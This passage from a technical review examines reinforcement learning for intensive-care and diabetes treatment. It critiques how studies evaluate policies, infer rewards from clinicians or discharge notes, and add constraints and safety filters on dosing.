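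Patients whose care matches a policy's advice can have better outcomes because they were easier to treat. Suppose half of all patients are easy cases, who average 20 ventilator-free days, and half are hard cases, who average 8. Doctors' choices match the policy in 70% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and following the policy has no effect on outcomes. Patients with matching care would still average 15.6 ventilator-free days and the others 12.0, a difference of 3.6 days. A similar difference would appear at any hospital where hard cases receive less standard treatment. Weighting removes it only if the records show which cases were hard.

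### Later patients at the same hospital

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* tested a policy on patients from a later year. Its method, PROP-RL, recommended each day whether to give loop diuretics, drugs that help the kidneys remove excess fluid. The researchers trained it on 29,765 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

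The policy recommends unusually few changes to clinical practice. It sorts patients into 60 states, leaves the decision to clinicians in 36 of them, and recommends what most clinicians already do in another 22. In the remaining two, it always recommends the drug, which clinicians gave about a third of the time. Patients in these two states were older than average, with mildly impaired kidneys and signs of excess fluid.

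The policy was much easier to evaluate than most because it stayed close to clinical practice. Its effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test set. Weighted importance sampling estimated that the policy would cut mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points. That is about 34 fewer deaths, compared with 35 fewer in the whole test set, so almost all of the apparent benefit comes from these stays. If clinicians withheld the drug in those states for reasons missing from the records, most of the benefit could disappear.

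The test covers only one year's change at one hospital, with the same record system and presumably many of the same doctors. But mortality rose from 5.2% in the training years to 6.2% in 2019, so the later patients or their care differed somewhat.

The researchers also checked whether their model of clinicians' habits still held in 2019. They used it to estimate mortality under the clinicians' own policy and got 6.2%, exactly the observed rate. This check apparently could not have failed, because the effective sample size was 6,805, the full test set. Every patient therefore had equal weight, and the estimate was just the observed death rate, whatever the clinicians did. A real test would have compared how often clinicians gave the drug in each state before 2019 and from 2019 onward.

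### Checks before using a policy elsewhere

The easiest check is to split data by hospital and by date instead of at random. Zhao argues that random splits hide differences between institutions and changes in practice, and proposes also varying staffing, protocols, record systems and available treatments. The GLUCOSE results support this argument, since the gain on the internal random split was more than three times the gain on the external test. A split by hospital does not replace one by date. OVISS was tested across hospitals but not on later years, and PROP-RL was tested on later years but not across hospitals.

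A second safeguard is to detect unfamiliar patients at the time of use. The distance measure that Wanjari used to penalise unusual records during training could also flag any new patient who is far from every patient in the training data. This would catch many changes in case mix. It would miss a patient whose hypertension the new hospital did not record, because the record would look like that of an ordinary patient without hypertension. It would also miss patients who look familiar but respond differently to treatment.

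A short history of a patient's glucose readings can reveal differences in physiology that are otherwise hidden. Kwon and colleagues built a glucose predictor as part of a safeguard that blocks risky recommendations. It combines several learned patterns, with weights fitted to each patient's recent readings. Across 90 virtual patients, the weights alone identified the right patient 32% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. A hospital could use this information to notice that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

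On unseen patients, fitting the predictor to each patient reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with fixed weights. The remaining error ranged from 0.4 mmol/L for adults with type 2 diabetes to 1.7 mmol/L for children with type 1. The safeguard discourages choices predicted to take glucose below 4.4 mmol/L, which is about 0.6 above the clinical limit. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the predictor rarely overestimates glucose by more than this margin. In five of the nine groups, the average error was larger than the margin, so the guarantee is probably weakest for the patients who most need it. The safeguard still raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points.

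Retraining on local data adapts a policy to a hospital's protocols and recording habits, but the hospitals that most need it may have the fewest patients. In the breathing-tube study, the San Diego hospital had 5,685 high-risk stays and the second hospital had 578. If a retrained policy kept a quarter of its effective sample size, as PROP-RL did in its disputed states, 578 stays would provide as much information as about 145. A 10% death rate estimated from 145 stays has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, too wide to detect most plausible benefits. Retraining also teaches the policy any bad habits in local practice.

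The remaining option is to let the policy abstain and defer to clinicians. PROP-RL provides the most direct evidence for this because it repeated the whole process without the deferral rule. Without the rule, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation patients, so none could be evaluated reliably. With the rule but only one random split of the training data and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians' 6.2%. The complete method, which compares ten splits and many state definitions, produced a policy with an estimated mortality of 5.7%. This comparison somewhat favours the complete method because it sets a single final policy against the worst of several.

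PROP-RL abstains when the choice of treatment seems to make little difference to the outcome. It doesn't check whether the patient is unfamiliar, so a patient unlike anyone in the Michigan records would still be assigned to one of the 60 states. If that state were one of the two disputed ones, the policy would recommend the drug just as it would for any other patient in that state. To make the policy abstain on unfamiliar patients, a new hospital would need a separate rule, with a threshold it sets and tests on its own records.

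## Learning rewards from clinicians, notes and preferences

Researchers hand-designed most of the rewards described so far, and they cannot determine from patient data how much weight each part should get. They can instead learn the reward from what doctors did or wrote about their patients, or from what patients prefer.

### Inferring a reward from past care

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best policy under a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which observed behaviour would be best. The reward is often a weighted sum of measurements with unknown weights. Most algorithms repeat two linked steps, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Typically, they find the best policy under the current weights, then adjust the weights so that this policy looks more like the experts' decisions.

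*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* gives another reason to use the method in medicine: hand-written rewards depend on personal experience, which varies between clinicians.

More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Suppose doctors start a vasopressor whenever blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg. They may want to save lives, keep the pressure above 65 or comply with a guideline, and all three goals would produce the same records. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy equally good. The choice of reward matters once conditions change. If a new drug raised blood pressure without improving survival, a policy trained to keep the pressure above 65 would use it, but one trained to save lives would not.

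*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observed behaviour alone does not determine the reward, because for any choice of long-term state values, some reward is consistent with both those values and the behaviour. In some cases, observing two decision-makers with the same reward but different discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. Two hospitals could provide such a comparison only if their doctors wanted exactly the same things and pursued them optimally.

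The assumption of optimal care causes a second problem, which *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* also raises. In a hypothetical example, 90% of patients survive if doctors start a vasopressor early and 85% if they start it late, but the doctors always start late. If survival is worth 100 points and death 0, inverse reinforcement learning must assign early treatment a penalty of at least 5 points to explain the doctors' choice. A policy trained on that reward will also start late. The doctors' decisions alone cannot show whether they are wrong about the drug or right to worry about its side effects.

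Several methods are meant to filter out clinicians' mistakes. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) infer a reward from intensive-care records, remove patients whose treatment deviated far from the consensus, and infer the reward again. This removes one doctor's lapses but not a mistake that most doctors share, and it could discard the few patients who were treated correctly. *Smart Imitator* notes that other methods copy only the decisions that led to good outcomes. Such a filter favours treatments given to patients who were less ill to begin with.

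*Towards Superhuman Imitation Learning for Sequential Head-and-Neck Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Corna, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a policy for outperforming doctors on relapse and long-term toxicity in a simulator. This avoids treating doctors as optimal, but researchers still choose the outcomes by hand, and the result depends on the simulator.

### Estimated mortality under learned rewards

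*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The reward was a weighted sum of changes in up to six measurements, each passed through the tanh function. Four came from sepsis guidelines: SOFA, its shorter bedside version, blood pressure and lactate. A tree-based model identified the other two, blood oxygen and clotting time, as the strongest predictors of death. The algorithm learned the weights and the policy together.

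| Measurements in the reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Both SOFA scores | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, oxygen, clotting time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
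| Clinicians' treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang concluded that the best reward combines guideline measurements with predictors of death, but their mortality figures are indirect. They estimated each policy's return with a doubly robust estimator, then converted the return to mortality using a curve from past patients. In that curve, patients whose recorded states and treatments had higher Q-values died less often. Those patients were probably healthier to begin with, so a policy with a higher estimated return will not necessarily achieve their death rate.

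Converting returns to mortality also requires every return to be on the same scale. Doubling all the weights in a reward doubles the return without changing the best policy, but it would change the mortality estimated from a fixed curve. Yu and Huang list one return for clinicians, which suggests a common scale, but they do not identify the reward used to calculate it or report the weights they learned.

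Their 95% margins of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points are too narrow. They built the curve from a fifth of the data, about 2,800 patients. Just counting deaths in a group that size gives a margin of 1.3 points, before adding any uncertainty about the policy or the estimator.

If inverse reinforcement learning fully succeeded, no policy could score higher than the clinicians' own treatment under the learned reward. Bayesian versions allow for random lapses, so a policy could improve by removing them. But the learned policies generally gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians, which looks more like a systematic difference than a correction of lapses. Either the reward does not explain the clinicians' decisions well, or the policy is exploiting errors in its value estimates. Confounding by indication would also lower the doses, because it makes intensive treatment look harmful.

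### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning does not assume that anyone acted optimally. It needs only judgements that one course of treatment was better than another, and both may have been poor. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the total rewards of two courses, R₁ and R₂, into the probability that a judge prefers the first:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities match the recorded judgements as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to both totals doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward.

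Hand-written rewards usually weigh efficacy against toxicity in the same way for every patient. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) estimates each patient's own weighting from a questionnaire, lets it change as the disease progresses, and recommends the treatment with the highest weighted total. In an invented example, drug A scores 0.8 for efficacy and 0.4 for safety, and drug B scores 0.6 and 0.7. A patient who puts more than 60% of the weight on efficacy should receive A, and anyone else should receive B.

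Clinicians express a preference whenever they override a system's recommendation. These overrides are valuable because each one compares two treatments for the same patient. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training the system on them, so that overrides become rarer as the system learns the clinicians' judgement. But overrides could also become rarer because clinicians tire of disagreeing, so a falling rate is not enough to show that the recommendations have improved.

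### Turning discharge summaries into a reward

Collecting judgements takes clinicians' time. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, obtained them from notes that doctors had already written. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and scored each patient's course:

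- 1: abrupt death, possibly with something that doctors could have changed
- 2: death after a prolonged or largely inevitable decline
- 3: survival with a very poor outcome, such as new long-term dialysis or discharge to a hospice
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

The model also rated each summary's relevance, meaning how much it revealed about sepsis treatment, from 0 to 1. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave exactly the same course score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 49% between the model and a clinician and 52% between two clinicians.

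Tan and colleagues paired patients with higher scores against patients with lower ones and trained a neural network to assign a reward to each state and treatment. For a pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is

Δ × η₁ × η₂ × log[1 + exp(m − (R₁ − R₂))]

where R₁ is the total reward of the better course, η₁ and η₂ are the relevance ratings, and m is a margin that grows with Δ. A pair scored 5 and 3, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, has a multiplier of 1.44. A pair scored 5 and 4 with the same ratings has half that. With the multiplier and margin removed, this is the loss for the Bradley-Terry formula.

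The team then trained a policy on this reward with conservative Q-learning, using 25,370 intensive-care stays. Clinicians mostly gave low doses regardless of severity. The policy also favoured minimal treatment for milder cases, but recommended moderate fluid and selective vasopressor use for patients with SOFA scores of 8 or more.

To judge the policy, the team measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones, and related that distance to outcomes after adjusting for age, severity and other characteristics. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation:

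| Outcome | Policy learned from notes | Policy trained on survival | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 0.99 |
| Days free of organ support in the first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Average fluid per four-hour step | +61 mL | +18 mL | +15 mL |

Tan and colleagues interpret this as comparable performance on mortality and better on recovery, with less treatment. They describe the results as associations, not causal effects. As with the AI Clinician, patients whose doses matched a policy may have been easier to treat.

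The random policy shows how misleading the measure can be. It uses no information about patients, yet patients whose doses were further from its choices came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. Distance from a random choice partly identifies patients who needed little treatment, which could explain this result. With five dose levels, a patient who received no drug is on average two levels away from a random choice, while a patient on the middle dose is only 1.2 levels away.

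The fluid result is close to circular. If a policy recommends low doses, patients who received high doses are by definition far from its recommendations, and they also have high fluid totals. The regression would show the same link even if the policy's advice were harmful.

The recovery outcomes are not independent of the reward either. The team instructed the language model to consider organ support, the reversal of shock and the place of discharge, then measured days free of organ support, time to the end of shock and the place of discharge. A reward fitted to those facts should track them better than one fitted to survival alone. When the team shuffled the scores among patients, the correlations nearly vanished, which confirms that the notes contain information about outcomes but not that the policy would improve them.

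In a test on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the notes policy's advantage over the survival policy on days free of organ support fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the two policies' confidence intervals overlapped. The team transferred the reward but retrained the policies on the Amsterdam records, so this tested only whether the reward generalises.

Each comparison is also between two patients, not between two treatments for the same patient. A man with metastatic cancer may have a worse score than an otherwise healthy woman with a treatable infection, however well his doctors treated him. Sicker patients also tend to get higher doses (confounding by indication), so a reward network that takes the dose as an input can learn that high doses are bad in themselves.

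### Adding guidance without changing the goal

If a reward is right but too sparse to learn from, researchers can add intermediate rewards that guide learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward at each step

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

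Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the additions sum to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero once the episode ends, only −Φ(first state) remains. Treatment cannot change a patient's first state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

An arbitrary bonus does not cancel in this way. Suppose a policy earns 3 points each time a patient's blood pressure recovers from low to normal. Compare that with a potential of 3 for normal pressure and 0 for low pressure, with γ = 0.99:

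| Two steps | Bonus for recovery | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal → normal → normal | 0 | −0.03 + 0.99 × (−0.03) = −0.06 |
| Normal → low → normal | 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 | −3 + 0.99 × 2.97 = −0.06 |

The bonus gives nearly 3 points for letting the pressure drop and then correcting it. The potential-based reward is the same for both courses, so the original reward determines which scores higher. In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

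Ng and colleagues also proved that potential differences are the only additions to a reward that preserve the optimal policy in every decision process. The theorem explains part of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, because two rewards that differ only by such a term make the same behaviour optimal. Adding such a term does not correct a bad original reward, because the optimal policy stays the same.

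### Does medR keep the guarantee?

*medR* uses a language model to write potential-based rewards for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. The model selects important measurements and writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code, each with the form

r = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λ × C(a)

The potential Φ is high when measurements are near their healthy range. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage long stays. C(a) is a penalty that rises with the dose.

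The health score, the discount for old measurements and the shrinking over time are inside Φ, so they don't break the guarantee. The dose penalty is outside Φ and does break it, as medR acknowledges. The penalty is meant to favour the gentler of two treatments with the same effect.

More importantly, medR has no original reward to preserve, because its designers deliberately left out survival. If the potential were zero at the end of every episode, its terms would cancel and only the dose cost would remain, so the best policy would be never to treat. In the medR derivation, the final potential is not zero, so the policy maximises γᵀΦ(final state) minus the total dose cost. This objective favours policies that reach good measurements at the last recorded step, and do so early and with little treatment.

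The potential term in one published sepsis reward function can score an early death above a full recovery. The potential has a maximum of 1 and halves every 48 hours. With hourly steps and a γ of 0.99, perfect measurements at hour 72 add 0.17 to the return, while a patient who dies at hour 24 with a final health score of 0.4 adds 0.22. Giving the lowest vasopressor dose for the first three hours subtracts 0.19, more than the recovery adds. The trained policy may not act on these incentives, because the algorithm considers only treatments that clinicians gave reasonably often.

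medR's designers check candidate rewards against a "ground-truth" score that combines survival with the share of time that SOFA stays within 2 points of its starting value. As written, the formula ignores the direction of change. A patient whose SOFA falls from 10 to 4 loses as much as one whose SOFA rises from 10 to 16.

Weighted importance sampling estimated the value of the sepsis policy at −12.4, compared with −54.5 for clinicians, a reported improvement of 77.3%. That percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale, which comes from a separate reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. For dialysis, medR's best result was −34.7, almost the same as the −35.0 of a policy trained on survival.

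The sepsis policy also matched the clinicians' combined dose in only about 26% of steps, so few patients, if any, probably received the recommended treatment throughout. The designers do not report an effective sample size. They compare medR with other rewards on the same three fitness measures they used to select it, so it should be expected to do better.

### Whose values, and tested on what

Learning a reward leaves the choice of values to whoever supplies the data. Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward that reflects the priorities and habits of the doctors in the records. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the people who wrote the instructions decided that discharge to a hospice should rank above death, while the evaluation's discharge scale scored both as zero. A dying patient who wanted comfort care might disagree with both the ranking and the scale. Questionnaires come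 closest to asking the person affected, but intensive-care patients are often too ill to answer.

These methods can still improve on a hand-written reward. For example, discharge summaries show whether a patient recovered fully or survived on permanent dialysis, but a reward based only on survival scores both outcomes the same.

Most of this work lacks a test on outcomes that were not used to build the reward. A simulator can provide one, because researchers know the true reward. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, in which survival scores +1 and death −1, so the team can check a policy learned from preferences against that reward. For hospital records, researchers could learn the reward from discharge summaries and then score every policy on outcomes the summaries could not contain, such as readmission or patients'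 own accounts of their health six months later. Policies would then not be judged by the reward they were trained on, though scoring them would still require off-policy evaluation.

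## Constraints and safeguards on what the policy may recommend

Any reward, whether researchers write it by hand or learn it from clinicians, reduces a patient's care to one number, so enough benefit in one place can offset harm in another. A safeguard restricts the policy's choices directly, by removing a dangerous treatment or limiting how often the policy may give it. Conservative learning differs because it steers a policy away from rare treatments. Alif and colleagues point out that a rarely given treatment is not necessarily unsafe, and that some dangerous decisions are common among clinicians.

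### Penalties, bans and limits

Suppose survival scores +100 and death −100, and researchers subtract 30 points for every unsafe dose. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so the policy will still give an unsafe dose if the estimated gain in the chance of survival exceeds 15 percentage points. That estimate may rest on a few patients who happened to survive. In an exact model, a penalty above 200 points would prevent the policy from giving the dose, but a neural network can still underestimate the penalty for a dose that was rare in the records.

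A ban does not depend on any estimate. The policy recommends

the treatment with the highest Q(s, a) among those the rule allows in state s

so a forbidden treatment stays out however high its Q-value is.

Some harms are tolerable if they are rare enough. For these, researchers use constrained reinforcement learning, which scores harm separately as a cost c and sets a limit d on it:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

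E is the average over patients. If c is 1 for each unsafe dose and 0 otherwise, and γ is close to 1, then d is roughly the number of unsafe doses allowed per patient. The usual way to solve the problem is to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

while adjusting λ during training. It rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare. A fixed penalty is the special case in which λ never changes.

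*Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement. Researchers cannot tell from a penalty's size how much harm will remain, so they have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, which took seven full training runs in one non-medical example. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can check a stated limit.

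They also prove that sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Here is an invented clinical version, with three candidate policies:

| Policy | Survivors per 100 patients | Unsafe doses per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90 | 10 |
| Moderate | 83 | 4 |
| Cautious | 80 | 0 |

If the hospital will accept at most five unsafe doses per 100 patients, the moderate policy is the best of the three. If the score instead subtracts c survivors for each unsafe dose, the moderate policy never ranks first, whatever the value of c. The aggressive policy scores highest when c is below 1, and the cautious policy scores highest when c is above 1. At c = 1, those two tie at 80 and the moderate policy scores 79.

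### What an average limit can hide

The limit in the constrained problem applies to an average, so a policy can meet it while exposing some patients to more risk than it permits. For example, a hospital could toss a coin for each patient to choose between the aggressive policy and the cautious one. This would give an average of 85 survivors and five unsafe doses per 100 patients, which meets the limit and beats the moderate policy, but the half treated aggressively would face twice the permitted risk.

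The same can happen to an identifiable group. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.05 unsafe doses per patient, and 50 of 1,000 patients have severe kidney disease. A policy that gives each of those 50 patients one unsafe dose, and gives nobody else any, averages exactly 0.05, so it satisfies the constraint while harming every patient with severe kidney disease.

A separate limit for the group would expose this, but researchers have to identify the group in advance and have enough patients in it to check the limit. Even if none of the 50 received an unsafe dose in a test, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Discounting also weakens the limit for harm that comes late. With a γ of 0.9, an unsafe dose after 20 steps counts as 0.12 of an immediate one.

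### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined the AI Clinician using AMLAS, a safety-engineering framework that traces each system hazard to a requirement for the machine-learning component. The analysis found that no hard-coded rule stopped the system from making obviously dangerous decisions, according to *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022), an account by two of the researchers.

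The team used expert opinion and earlier research to define four such decisions, which involve giving too little or too much of each drug. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid. The last column shows how often clinicians made the unsafe choice when the situation arose.

| Hazard | Situation | Unsafe choice | Clinicians' rate |
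|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low blood pressure | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| B. Excessive blood pressure | Mean pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C. Untreated lack of fluid | Mean pressure 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
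| D. Fluid overload | Mean pressure 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum fluid dose (above 240 mL an hour) | 37.4% of 9,409 |

In A, B and D, the original AI Clinician made the unsafe choice less often than clinicians did. The difference in C, which had few cases, was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each unsafe decision in the records.

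| Policy | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained policy recommended low vasopressor doses more often, which the team thought might be a correction for untreated low blood pressure. But the penalty removed only about 6% of the original policy's unsafe recommendations. When one of the hazards could arise, the retrained policy still made the unsafe choice about one time in eight. A rule that checked the patient's measurements before showing a recommendation would have cut that rate to zero.

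The AI Clinician's coarse states may explain why the penalty had so little effect. If the retrained version kept the original 750 patient groups, it had to choose one treatment for everyone in a group. In a group where only 10% of records show a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment would be 3 points instead of 30.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, since the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. The penalties themselves could account for most of that fall, since at the retrained policy's error rate they would subtract about 8 points over a 14-step stay. The estimates are hard to believe in any case. The estimated value for clinicians was 0, which would mean that about half of the patients died, while the original study's estimate was 56.9. A value of 99.5 is also well above the value of about 88 for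 a patient who survives an average stay.

It is also unclear how many of the clinicians' decisions were mistakes. When clinicians left low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so the clinicians may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the team tried to exclude them. Others may have needed unusual treatment, such as having their blood pressure kept high after a brain haemorrhage.

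### Limits on sudden changes

A dose that is safe in itself can be dangerous if it differs too much from the previous one. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of minutes or less, so doctors adjust it gradually. A sudden drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, counted how many of 2,160 test patients would experience the largest possible change in vasopressor dose in one four-hour step, from none to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute or the reverse. This happened to 2.6% of patients under the clinicians' care and would have happened to 35% under a policy from a deep Q-network.

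The team made two changes. They added the latest change in dose to the patient's state, and they added this term to the training loss:

λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The share of patients with a maximal jump fell to 7.9%, still three times the clinicians' rate. The policy also gave vasopressors at 24% of steps instead of 38%. Its estimated value fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for clinicians, so the safer policy lost about three-quarters of the apparent gain over clinicians.

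The penalty covers very few dose changes. The five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so even a jump from the second level to the fifth, a change of 0.746, is just small enough to avoid the penalty. As written, the penalty term may also have had little direct effect on training. The recommended dose comes from a fixed list, so it does not shift when training slightly adjusts the network, and the usual training method learns only from such shifts. The extra information in the state may account for most of the effect, but Jia and colleagues reported results only for both changes together.

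Roggeveen and colleagues banned some recommendations outright in their ventilator policies. They divided oxygen concentration and end-expiratory pressure (the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out) into levels, and allowed the policy to move each setting by at most one level an hour. The policy could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. It could choose any option for a patient not yet on a ventilator.

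No recommendation can break this rule, but the rule also blocks large changes that a patient needs. If a patient's oxygen levels collapse, moving from the lowest oxygen setting to the highest could take three hourly steps. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians can therefore make better decisions than the restricted policy.

The Q-values are also inconsistent with the restriction, because the team trained each model without it and applied it only when choosing a treatment. Each Q-value is therefore calculated as if the policy could make large jumps later, which the restriction forbids. Applying the restriction inside the Bellman update would remove the mismatch.

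### Inferring the constraint from clinicians

A hand-written limit can produce a policy that is safe only because it withholds treatment. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) tested a cost function that added 1 for giving more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and another 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. The resulting policy almost stopped using vasopressors, with a highest dose of 0.0011.

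One proposed method infers the cost from clinicians' behaviour. A model of patient care first generates risky courses of treatment by aiming for an unrealistically high reward. Using the patient's whole history, a second network learns to assign low costs to the clinicians' recorded courses and high costs to the generated ones. Finally, a policy maximises reward while keeping the learned cost below a limit.

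| Recommendation | Clinicians | Unconstrained policy (DDPG) | Policy with inferred constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% |
| Change in dose above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the constrained policy never recommended a dose above 0.11. Fang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range. A policy capped near the bottom of that range would undertreat many patients in severe shock. Such a policy will always look better in studies that count only overdoses, which is why the hazards defined for the AI Clinician include underdosing.

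Other results in the paper conflict with that maximum. The root-mean-square difference from the clinicians' vasopressor doses was 1.13 for the policy but only 0.32 for never giving the drug. On the same patients and scale, a policy that never exceeded 0.11 could differ from the clinicians by at most 0.43 (0.32 plus 0.11). The paper's estimates of the policy's value also conflict with each other, since it ranked first of ten under weighted importance sampling and last under a doubly robust estimator.

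Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method treats clinicians' care as optimal, so it cannot detect mistakes that most clinicians share. The learned cost rose with organ failure, lactate and mortality. Fang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cost measures the quality of decisions, but a cost that measured only how sick the patient was would show the same pattern.

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan and colleagues use two constraints to deal with unsafe habits in the recorded care. One keeps the patient's states and treatments within regions that the data supports. The other adds physiological limits from medical knowledge, which still apply where the recorded care was unsafe. They prove that policies meeting both constraints stay in safe regions and come close to the best performance the data can support.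 Their estimate that the method would reduce sepsis mortality by 78% deserves the same suspicion as other retrospective estimates.

### Filters at the time of use

A filter checks each recommendation just before anyone sees it. It can use the patient's exact measurements, and a hospital can change the filter's rules without retraining the policy.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined constrained training with a filter on the policy's decisions. They took four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines and tested the system on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. They first trained a policy using implicit Q-learning with an adjustable penalty for breaking the constraints. Its violation rate was 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared. The filter then reduced the rate to 0.41% by changing about 21% of the policy's decisions.

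The filter therefore accounted for most of the reduction in violations. Constrained training alone left a violation rate of more than one in five, far too high for a system meant to follow guidelines. The constrained policy's survival rate was 78.4% (± 1.8 points). Alif and colleagues found a rate of 78.0% on the same benchmark when treatments were chosen at random, so the result is no evidence that the policy treats sepsis well.

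A filter needs a prediction when the danger lies in the future. The one that Kwon and colleagues built for diabetes uses different rules at three glucose levels:

- Below 3.3 mmol/L, it blocks insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrate, without consulting any model.
- From 3.3 to 4.4 mmol/L, it leaves the policy's choice alone.
- Above 4.4 mmol/L, it predicts glucose for the policy's most likely insulin doses, each paired with every meal option, and penalises those that lead to danger.

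The team turned the filter off in the middle range because small prediction errors there made it overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrate. This choice is surprising because the range includes 3.9 mmol/L, the clinical limit for low glucose.

The predictive check also makes risky options less likely rather than banning them. It subtracts a finite amount from the logarithm of a risky option's probability, so a confident policy can partly override it. If the amount were 5, a policy that gave a risky dose a 90% probability would give it 6% after filtering, and one that gave it 99% would still give it 40%.

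### Learning which treatments to avoid

Most filters require someone to write their rules. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, instead proposed using data from patients who died to learn which treatments to avoid, without trying to find the best one. They argue that this is much easier with limited data. Records may contain enough bad outcomes to identify a treatment to avoid, even if they are not sufficient to identify the best alternative.

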